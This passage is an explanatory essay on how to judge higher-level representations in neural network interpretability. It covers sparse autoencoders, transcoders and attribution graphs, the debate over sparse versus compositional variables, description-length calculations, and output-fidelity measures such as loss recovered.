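# How to judge higher-level representations used to explain neural networks

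## What higher-level representations are and what a judgement of them must cover

A higher-level representation of a neural network is a small set of variables that summarises a much larger set of measurements of the network's internal activity. Researchers use these summaries in mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks to explain how a trained network computes its outputs in terms people can follow. Most of the research concerns large language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Current tools split such a model's activity into thousands or millions of fine-grained features, far more than anyone can read, so researchers group or summarise the features and use the result to explain the model's behaviour. An explanation built on badly chosen groups can mislead even if every feature in them is sound,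 so researchers need to test the groups as well as the features.

### Activations, features and superposition

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Some of these numbers are the outputs of single neurons. Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several things with no evident connection. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

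Two hypotheses would explain this, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) builds on both. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept such as "Texas" as a direction in the space of its activation vectors, not as a single neuron. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space has only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more that are nearly so. Because these directions overlap slightly, concepts can interfere with each other, but the interference is small when few of them are present at once.

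### Sparse autoencoders

If the concepts are directions, a second network can try to recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. The encoder takes the activation vector z and computes one value per latent:

h = ReLU(zE + b)

Here E is a learned matrix, b a learned list of offsets, and ReLU a function that turns negative numbers into zero. There are many more latents than entries in z. The decoder then rebuilds the vector, using a matrix D whose rows are the directions of the latents and another list of offsets c:

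ẑ = hD + c

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses.

A small example shows how the two terms affect the loss. Let z = (3, 4), and let the dictionary have three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with offsets −3.5, −4.5 and −0.2, and the decoder's offsets are zero. Multiplying z by the directions gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding the offsets gives −0.5, −0.5 and 4.8, and applying ReLU gives h = (0, 0, 4.8). The decoder returns (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 0.04. With α = 0.4, the penalty is 1.92 and the loss is 1.96. In contrast, h = (3, 4, 0) would reconstruct z exactly, but its penalty would be 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.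 The loss is therefore lower with one active latent and a small error than with two active latents and no error.

If the first two directions stand for "Texas" and "city", and the third for "city in Texas", the penalty is lower for the specific latent than for the two general ones. This is one cause of feature splitting, in which a large dictionary covers a single concept with many narrow latents.

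Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, L0, the average number of latents active on a token, was below 300, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, the average latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, is therefore less than 1 in 110,000. The dimension of that dictionary's representation, the number of variables it has, active or not, is about 34 million.

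### Transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a network's state at one place, but an explanation of behaviour also needs the steps between states. In a language model, attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within each position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

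Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. If a(k) holds the feature values at layer k, the reconstruction at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = a(1)D(1→ℓ) + a(2)D(2→ℓ) + … + a(ℓ)D(ℓ→ℓ)

with a separate learned decoder matrix for each pair of layers. Putting these reconstructions in the place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model, a surrogate that runs on features where the original runs on neurons. Its errors build up from layer to layer. For the study of one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model: they add the missing part back in at each layer, and they hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values the original model had on that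 prompt.

The local replacement model is built to match the original model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models produce that output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues look for such evidence by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

An attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

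A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes by which the source's output reaches the target's input. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the activation function, so the graph breaks each feature's activity down into contributions from earlier nodes. It does not account for why attention moved information from one position to another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added an account of the attention patterns.

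### Why researchers group features, and the Dallas prompt

These graphs are large. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that graphs for a short factual prompt usually contain 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Pruning the less influential nodes with the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Annotating one fully by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*.

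Many distinctions between features also make no difference on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" with the acronym NDAG. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treated them as one variable, called a supernode.

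The best-known example of such a grouping comes from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it, with the word "Fact:" in front, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out Texas on the way or has simply memorised the completion. After grouping the features by hand, they could draw the main paths in two lines:

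- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

"Say Austin" labels features that raise the probability of the token "Austin". The full graph also contained a shortcut running alongside the two-step route.

A diagram like this predicts how the model will respond when its features are changed. When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Dallas features below zero in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This example is one of their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

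A prompt's features can be grouped in more than one way. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a human-made graph on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, places 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo started from a graph of 1,182 features, and their automatic procedure placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. The two diagrams look about equally simple, although the automatic one contains about 22 times as many features. On Neuronpedia's replacement score, which measures the share of influence from input tokens to output that passes through grouped features, the automatic grouping scores 0.53 and the human one 0.30. Someone who wants a short list of clean examples of "Texas" features may still prefer the human version.

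### Three ways of building upward

The first way is to take the features as they are and group them afterwards into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Otherwise, they choose the grouping to suit the claim they are making. They tried clustering algorithms but found none that covered all the groupings they needed, though more recent automatic methods do better. Each of their supernodes is defined for a single prompt. A different prompt about Texas may activate a different subset of the Texas features, which makes it hard to tell whether the same higher-level feature is involved in both.

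Researchers can also build the levels in during training. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs to learn several nested reconstructions at once. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and so must each larger block that contains the previous one, up to the whole dictionary. This pushes the early latents to capture general features and leaves the later ones free to specialise. In a related method, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* trains a second SAE on the latents of a first, breaking them into parts that several latents may share. The decomposition leaves an error, and the parts are not always more basic than the latents they came from. The paper compares this to the natural sciences, where cells and organisms are both useful levels of description.

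The third approach replaces the large dictionary with a small, fixed set of summary variables, which may all be active at the same time. Similarly, a paint shop could describe each tin with one of a thousand named shades or with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Researchers have described arithmetic in language models in both ways. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition in an 18-layer model, many of them as narrow as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They compare this with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found low-dimensional subspaces that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only those subspaces preserved much of the performance on addition.

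### The questions a judgement must answer

Ameisen and colleagues doubt that any one number can measure how well a graph describes a model. They separate interpretability (whether people understand the parts), sufficiency (whether the parts account for the behaviour) and mechanistic faithfulness (whether the model works the way the graph describes). They did not score how coherent their supernodes were, and they chose not to measure the sufficiency of the simplified diagrams, which often omit uninteresting but necessary parts of the computation.

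For higher-level representations it helps to divide the matter more finely, into six questions:

- How many variables are there? The short Dallas diagram has five.
- How dense is each one? A "capital" variable should be active on many more prompts than a "Dallas" variable.
- How close does a surrogate that runs on these variables come to the original model's outputs? This is surrogate fidelity.
- How informative is each variable, measured as the number of bits by which knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the output?
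- How coherent is each one? A group labelled "Texas" should contain features that concern Texas.
- How causally accurate is the whole? Changing the Texas variable should change the model in the way the diagram predicts.

Even for a tidy graph, the answer to the last question can differ from the answers to the others. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through successive layers. The cross-layer version combines the repeated Copenhagen features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it omits this mutual reinforcement, which may occur in the original model.

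Two extreme representations show why good answers to some of the questions are not enough. Suppose a model is given fifty equally likely prompts of the Dallas type, one for each US state, and gets every capital right.

The first extreme has one variable per possible input. Each of its fifty variables is active on exactly one prompt, and a lookup table from variable to capital reproduces the model's outputs perfectly. Every variable has a clear label, and only one is active at a time. But each variable is off for 49 of the 50 prompts, so its value supplies on average only about 0.14 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the right capital. The table has no entry for Houston, and it can't feasibly be extended to all inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. The table also couldn't have predicted what happened when Lindsey and colleagues put California features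 into the Dallas prompt, because no input corresponds to that mixture.

The opposite extreme has a single variable whose value is the model's entire internal state. It has the smallest possible dimension and is active on every input. It carries all 5.6 bits, and a surrogate that runs on it makes no errors because that surrogate is the original model. The variable also passes a causal test, since replacing the state on the Dallas prompt with the state on the Oakland prompt changes the output to "Sacramento", as predicted. But the only accurate label for the variable is "everything", and stating its value takes as many bits as stating every activation in the network. Both extremes have perfect surrogate fidelity, but neither contains a variable for Texas.

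## Arguments and calculations about size: dimension, density and description length

A representation can be small because it has few variables (low dimension) or because few of them are active at once (low density). SAEs raise the dimension to lower the density. In GPT-2, the activation vector has 768 entries, nearly all of them nonzero on every token. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the example of a published SAE for this model with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. The SAE therefore has 33 times as many variables as the activation vector, but a twelfth as many are active at once. L0, the average number of active variables, equals the dimension multiplied by the average density, which is the fraction active: 25,000 × 0.0026 = 65.

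Researchers disagree about which kind of smallness an explanation needs.

### The network that draws animals

Much of the argument took place in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. One commenter, johnswentworth, wanted researchers to look for a fairly small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network, so that they could ignore everything else. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability researchers already do this, since SAEs are meant to find sparsity. Lucius Bushnaq answered that SAEs do almost the opposite. He defined a low-dimensional summary of n numbers as a fixed set of fewer than n variables that is enough to recover their state, and an SAE has more than n latents. Most latents are zero, so one can write their values down compactly, but he thought this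 amounts to undoing the SAE and compressing the activations some other way.

Bushnaq illustrated the kind of explanation he would prefer with an imaginary network that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture by geometric rules, without using a variable for "giraffe". Bushnaq guesses that an SAE trained on the later layers while users ask for a great many animals would find "giraffe" and "elephant" latents, and that a larger dictionary would add "fat giraffe". These latents are sparse and easy to label, but a researcher who studied only them would learn little about how the network draws.

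If someone sets the fifty numbers to values that describe a unicorn, the network draws one, even if the training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could never have produced those values. A list of animal latents gives no reason to expect this result.

Bushnaq claims that good summary variables are compositional, meaning that they can all be active together in any combination, so a few of them cover an enormous number of situations. His example is the temperature and volume of a gas, where knowing one gives no information about the other. Sparse latents, by contrast, carry overlapping information, because if "giraffe" is active, nearly all the other animal latents must be off. He suspects that most human concepts are compositional summaries too. An SAE trained on a network that computes only with the two variables "tree" and "size" might learn the latents "bush", "fir"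 and "house" instead.

Nanda had argued that SAEs provide evidence of superposition. If an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and half of them are interpretable, there must be eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. On Bushnaq's account, this shows only that the data contain those regularities and that the activations preserve them. (Sam Marks reported in the same discussion that SAEs trained on a network with random weights looked much worse, so the latents can't come from the data alone.) Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a broader argument that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is likely to produce features of the activations, which may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. In the discussion under the post, one of its authors agreed that this argument was not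 conclusive, and added that even if a researcher notices compositional structure in the activations, it remains open whether the model uses it.

### Sparse across tasks, dense within each

The main reply to Bushnaq, from a commenter called nostalgebraist, was that the animal-drawing network does the same task on every input, while a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one of them on any given input. Each task may well have its own compositional code, like the fifty numbers for animals. Joining all these codes into one would take far more variables than the activation vector has entries, and more than an SAE has latents. Most of the combinations would also be nonsense, such as a particular height for the animal in a drawing and a particular mood for the verb in a Latin sentence. So the model reuses the same directions for different purposes in different tasks. On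 this view, an SAE should separate the tasks and leave the code within each task as dense as it needs to be.

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common tasks and describes each with its own fifty variables. The full list has 50,000 variables, of which fifty are active at once. The variable "furriness" is active on 100% of inputs in the drawing task but only 0.1% of inputs overall, so its density depends on which inputs the researcher counts. Bushnaq could therefore call this variable dense while nostalgebraist called it sparse, and both would be right.

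In the reply, nostalgebraist also predicts that dictionary size can affect which latents an SAE learns. The sparsity penalty favours 1,000 narrow animal latents, one active at a time, over fifty that fire together. But at 1,000 latents per task, a dictionary for the model above would need a million latents, compared with 50,000 at fifty per task. An SAE trained on all the tasks together may therefore learn the compositional code because its dictionary is too small for the narrow latents, though nostalgebraist accepts that with one task and a big dictionary it would behave as Bushnaq describes.

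Sparsity doesn't always favour the narrow latents either. Suppose two groups of variables are independent, and three members of each are active at a time. One latent per variable gives an L0 of six, while one latent for every pair of variables across the groups gives nine. If only one member of each group is active, the L0 is two with separate latents and one with pair latents. SAEs can therefore find compositional variables in some cases and hide them in others, and the result doesn't depend on how later layers use the activations in either case.

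Applied to language models, the two positions lead to different expectations:

- **Number of variables.** Suppose a researcher counts how many variables a layer must pass on to preserve the model's output, first on one task and then on a growing mixture of tasks. If Bushnaq's picture holds for the whole model, the number should level off well below the width of the layer. On nostalgebraist's picture, it should be small for each task and keep growing as tasks are added.
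- **Joint activity.** On nostalgebraist's view, latents should fire in groups, with perhaps dozens active together whenever a certain task comes up. If Bushnaq is right about what SAEs find, each situation should instead have its own narrow latent, and larger dictionaries should bring ever narrower ones.
- **New combinations.** Both sides expect compositional variables within a task. Setting them to a combination that never occurs in the data, as with the unicorn, should then produce a sensible result. Narrow latents give no such guarantee.

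The low-dimensional subspaces for addition that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, discussed in the previous section, fit the expectation that a single task has a compact, dense code. But the dictionary of Ameisen and colleagues, which had to cover many kinds of text, still used thousands of features for addition, many of them narrow, so its limited number of features did not force it into the compact code. A network may also use both kinds of variable. If one later component reads "giraffe" as a single direction and another reads "size", no single list of variables would suit every part of the network.

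### Latents that are active much of the time

If some of a model's variables are dense, SAEs should sometimes find dense latents, even though SAE training discourages them. Many SAEs do contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which researchers long suspected were faults of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

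They trained an SAE on the activations of layer 25, at the end of the model, and identified its dense latents. They then removed the subspace spanned by these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training itself made some latents dense, new dense ones should have appeared in the remaining space. Hardly any did, while the control SAE had many more. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents either, whose number stayed about the same after the first 100,000 steps or so.

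The dense latents also tend to come in antipodal pairs, which are two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent i with every other latent j and took the highest value of

s(i) = max over j of [sim(encoder i, encoder j) × sim(decoder i, decoder j)]

where sim is the cosine similarity: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If both similarities are close to −1, their product is close to 1. (Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can go either way from zero. To count the variables in a dictionary, one should therefore count such a pair as one.

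Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense latents represent, and found six kinds:

| Kind of dense latent | What its activity follows |
| --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic or entity is current in this particular text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next; some control how certain the prediction is |
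| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a word such as "the" |
| Principal component | The single direction in which the activations vary most |

There is causal evidence for two of these kinds. Removing the direction of one nullspace pair made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation step at its original scale. This suggests that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence through that step. The two latents of one context-binding pair seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other while it wrote a continuation, and used another language model to judge which topic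 the continuation resembled. When this judge was given examples of the latents' activity from the same text, it called 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the pairs that responded best. With examples from other texts, the figure was 53% to 80%.

This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that models reuse the same directions for different purposes, but Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to put into words. It also makes it harder to judge a variable by its label, because the only label that holds across all texts would be something like "the current topic".

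Some researchers have added a penalty to the SAE loss for latents that are active too often. The removal experiment gives a reason for caution. If the density comes from the activations, a penalty can't eliminate it, and the SAE must either leave part of the activations out of its reconstruction or split a single dense variable among many sparser latents. Position in the sentence, for example, matters for almost every token, so an explanation that has to be sparse everywhere couldn't represent it well.

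Density doesn't show that a latent is a good representation either. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where dense latents span a real subspace, the individual latents may not match the variables the model uses, because they are active together so often that many choices of axes reconstruct the activations equally well. Most of the interpretation also relies on SAEs for one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

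### Counting bits

When one representation has fewer variables and another has fewer active variables, dimension and density rank their sizes differently. Description length combines both measures into the number of bits needed to send someone the representation's values on one token.

For a dense code, the sender and the friend agree on the order of the variables beforehand, and the sender transmits every value. With d variables and b bits for each value, the cost is

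DL(dense) = d × b

A sparse code has m latents, of which k are active. The sender transmits only the k nonzero values, but must also state which latents they belong to. There are m! / (k!(m − k)!) ways to choose k latents out of m, and picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. The cost is therefore

DL(sparse) = log₂[m! / (k!(m − k)!)] + k × b

If m = 16,384, k = 40 and b = 7, listing the forty latents takes 40 × 14 = 560 bits, because 16,384 is 2¹⁴. The latents can be listed in 40! orders, but the order doesn't matter, so we can subtract log₂ 40!, or about 159 bits. That leaves about 401 bits to identify the latents. Their values take another 40 × 7 = 280 bits, for a total of about 681 bits. Bushnaq's fifty variables take 50 × 7 = 350 bits.

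The result depends heavily on k. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, mentions a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models, and Joseph Bloom replied that the true number might be much higher. At seven bits per value, the costs are:

| Code | Number of variables | Active at once | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 50 | 50 | 350 |
| Sparse | 16,384 | 20 | 359 |
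| Sparse | 16,384 | 40 | 681 |
| Sparse | 16,384 | 100 | 1,575 |

A representation with 16,384 variables, only twenty of them active, can therefore take about as many bits as one with fifty variables. The formula also shows how dimension trades off against density. With forty active latents, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, or forty bits in all. Each latent that no longer needs to be active saves 16 or 17 bits. Doubling the dictionary therefore shortens the description only if the same activations can be described with 37 or fewer active latents.

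These comparisons hold only if the codes describe the activations equally well. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports an extreme case, k-means clustering, which sorts activation vectors into a fixed number of clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. This is a sparse code with an L0 of one, and only the cluster's index has to be sent, which takes 14 bits per token with about 16,000 clusters. The clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while SAEs often explain 90% or more. A researcher who looked only at description length would pick the clusters, and would prefer a single cluster even more, since it takes zero bits. The usual procedure is therefore to fix an accuracy and then look for the shortest code that reaches it.

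Even at equal accuracy, the shortest code need not be the one the network uses. Suppose the animal-drawing network only ever draws 1,000 standard animals, all equally often. Naming the animal takes about 10 bits, while sending the fifty numbers separately takes 350. The list of animals gives the shorter code, although the network draws with the fifty numbers. If each animal can be fat or thin, furry or smooth, and so on, the list soon becomes impossibly long, and the fifty numbers give the shorter code. Which code is shorter therefore depends on which animals occur in the data. The unicorn never occurs, so it doesn't affect the description length, and only an intervention on the network could show that the network can draw one.

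### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this measure into a method for choosing among SAEs. They set an error tolerance, train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within it, and round the latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They then compute each SAE's average message length from how often each latent takes each value, since common values can have shorter codes than rare ones. They choose the SAE with the shortest average message and call it an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor for statistical models.

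They tested the method by training SAEs directly on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had to reach a mean squared error of 0.0150, and rounding the active values to about five bits changed this error by only about 0.0001. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents produced long messages because each message had to include many values, and their latents looked like small pieces of digits. In very wide dictionaries with few active latents, identifying the active ones took up most of the message, and the latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest messages came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

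This result is encouraging because a person might also describe a digit by its strokes, and the method finds them without referring to human judgement. The evidence is limited, though, because the MNIST images are simple and the researchers judged the latents by looking at a sample of them. The method also requires training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. And because the SAEs compressed images rather than a network's activations, the result doesn't show whether the strokes match variables inside a network.

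Two toy calculations in the paper show where description length and sparsity diverge. Both use the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the average number of bits needed to record whether an event with probability p has happened.

The first calculation concerns feature splitting. Suppose "Texas" and "city" are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, which takes 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 bits to describe. Or it can have three latents that are never active together, for "Texas without a city", "a city outside Texas" and "city in Texas". If the two concepts are unrelated, both are present on 1% of tokens, and splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If the concepts usually occur together, on 8% of tokens, splitting lowers both L0 and the description length, which falls to 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08)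 = 0.685 bits. Splitting lowers L0 whenever the concepts occur together at all, but it shortens the description only if they do so often enough.

The other calculation concerns features at different levels of generality, such as "animal" and "bird". A conventional SAE might have one latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird". Suppose half the inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. The two latents then take 2 × H(0.25) = 1.62 bits to encode. A hierarchical code first records whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes H(0.5) + 0.5 × H(0.5) = 1.5 bits. However, L0 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because "animal" and "bird" can now be active together. The general variable therefore shortens the code while making it less sparse. For anyone building higher-level features, this is the more important of the two results, since a feature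 that covers several narrower ones is denser than each of them.

### Independent additivity

A short message can still be unreadable. A compressed computer file takes fewer bits than the original text, but no single part of it means anything until someone decompresses the whole. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If z is a list of feature values made up of the separate features z₁, z₂ and so on, and e(z) is the explanation of z, then

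e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The plus sign means ordinary addition for activation vectors and, for explanations in words, putting the words together, as in "big blue ball". If features combine this way, a person can study one at a time and predict the effect of changing it without checking the others. Otherwise there is too much to learn, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs, and any pair might have a joint meaning that differs from the meanings of its parts.

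The requirement also determines how to count the bits, because the total must be the sum of the bits needed for each feature. It excludes powerful nonlinear decoders, which might compress activations further but would mix the features up. It does allow trees in which a feature such as "bird" can be active only when its parent "animal" is active, since a reader can still understand each tree by itself. A group of variables that belong together, like the fifty numbers for animals, could count as a single feature with many dimensions. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication of Anthropic's interpretability team, care much more that features behave linearly than that each has only one dimension. They expect most interpretability work to adapt easily if some features have several dimensions.

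The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because any linear decoder satisfies it for activation vectors. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that even the raw activations satisfy it in this sense, although nobody can interpret those. Satisfying it doesn't show that the explanations in words, or the effects on the output, are also additive. In the animal-drawing network, for example, the effect of more furriness on the picture may well depend on the animal's size. A person would then have to understand some of the fifty numbers together, even though they are separate variables.

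### Whether SAEs shorten descriptions at all

One objection is that SAEs may not give shorter descriptions in any useful sense. They use few active latents, but they need a larger dictionary, and their reconstructions leave out part of the activations.

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a comparison for GPT-2 that seems to answer it, in which the SAE gives a shorter description than either a dense or a sparse extreme. They use a simpler formula, k × (b + log₂ m), which is slightly wasteful because it also encodes the order of the latents. For the SAE with 25,000 latents (m), 65 active (k) and seven bits per value (b), it gives 1,405 bits per token, or about 1,100 without the order. At the dense extreme, sending all 768 activations takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, they imagine one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and give a figure of 13,993 bits.

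A reader of the forum version could not reproduce the last figure, which is wrong by the paper's own formula. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences, and naming one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits. Adding the seven bits for the value gives 2,006, but the published figure multiplies 1,999 by 7. Multiplying would make sense only if the sender had to transmit 1,999 separate values, but here a single latent is active. The sender could even leave out the value, since the name of the sequence already determines the activations. After the correction, the SAE's message is still shorter, but the extreme sparse code's message is less than one and a half times as long, rather than ten times. The extreme sparse code also takes fewer bits than sending the raw activations, whereas in the published figures it took more than twice as many.

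The main problem with using one latent per sequence is the size of the dictionary, which the receiver needs to decode the messages. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but then set it aside because the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. A decoder with 25,000 × 768 entries at eight bits each takes about 154 million bits. If every token saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens, and researchers train SAEs on a billion or more. A dictionary with an entry for each possible sequence would have about 10⁶⁰² entries, and no amount of text could save enough bits to offset that.

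A more serious objection is that the SAE loses part of the activations. *Methodological disaster zone* argues that SAEs lose information because they are pushed to be sparse, and that without this pressure they could reproduce their input almost perfectly. The SAE in the GPT-2 comparison explains 93% of the variance, whereas the 5,376 bits for the raw activations encode them almost exactly. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, but a rough calculation suggests that it is more than slightly unfair. Information theory shows that numbers can be encoded with an error of 7% of their variance using at most ½ × log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits each, if many are encoded together, or at most 1,473 bits for 768 activations. At equal accuracy, the SAE's advantage over the raw activations therefore falls from 3,971 bits per token to between 70 and 370, depending on how one counts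 the bits used to name the latents. The SAE's advantage would be larger with real encoding schemes, which need somewhat more bits than the theoretical minimum, or with shorter names for common latents. It would be smaller if the dense code took into account that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Whether this SAE compresses GPT-2's activations thus depends mainly on how much the missing 7% matters to the model, which can't be determined from variance alone.

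## Output comparisons: how closely a surrogate reproduces the model

How much it matters that an SAE fails to reconstruct some of the variance depends on what later layers do with that variance. Researchers measure this by replacing the model's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the outputs. The altered model is a surrogate that keeps the rest of the original. Other surrogates receive the same inputs but have to reproduce the original's outputs without using any of its parts.

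### Four measures, from activations to answers

Variance explained compares the reconstruction ẑ with the activation vector z and ignores the output:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖z − ẑ‖²) / (average of ‖z − z̄‖²)

Here z̄ is the mean activation vector, so an SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reproduced every activation exactly would score 1. The measure weights all variance equally. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, with variances of 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. An SAE that copies the first entry exactly and replaces the second with its mean explains 99% of the variance but removes all the variation the later layers use.

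Loss recovered takes the later layers into account. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Let L(M) be the loss of the original model, L(S) the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L(0) the loss when the activations are all set to zero. Then

loss recovered = [L(0) − L(S)] / [L(0) − L(M)]

If these losses are L(M) = 2, L(S) = 3 and L(0) = 12 in natural logarithms, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the baseline instead replaced the activations with their mean and gave a loss of 7, the same SAE would recover 80%. For this reason, many researchers prefer to report the increase in loss, L(S) − L(M).

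Variance explained and loss can respond differently to the same change in an SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally brought the loss closer to the original. The measures also differed across layers for SAEs on the MLP outputs or on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). The model kept most of its performance with SAEs on the first two layers, lost much more around layers 2 to 4, and lost gradually less in later layers, while the variance explained remained substantial throughout.

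An unchanged loss can still hide changes in the output, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, and gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

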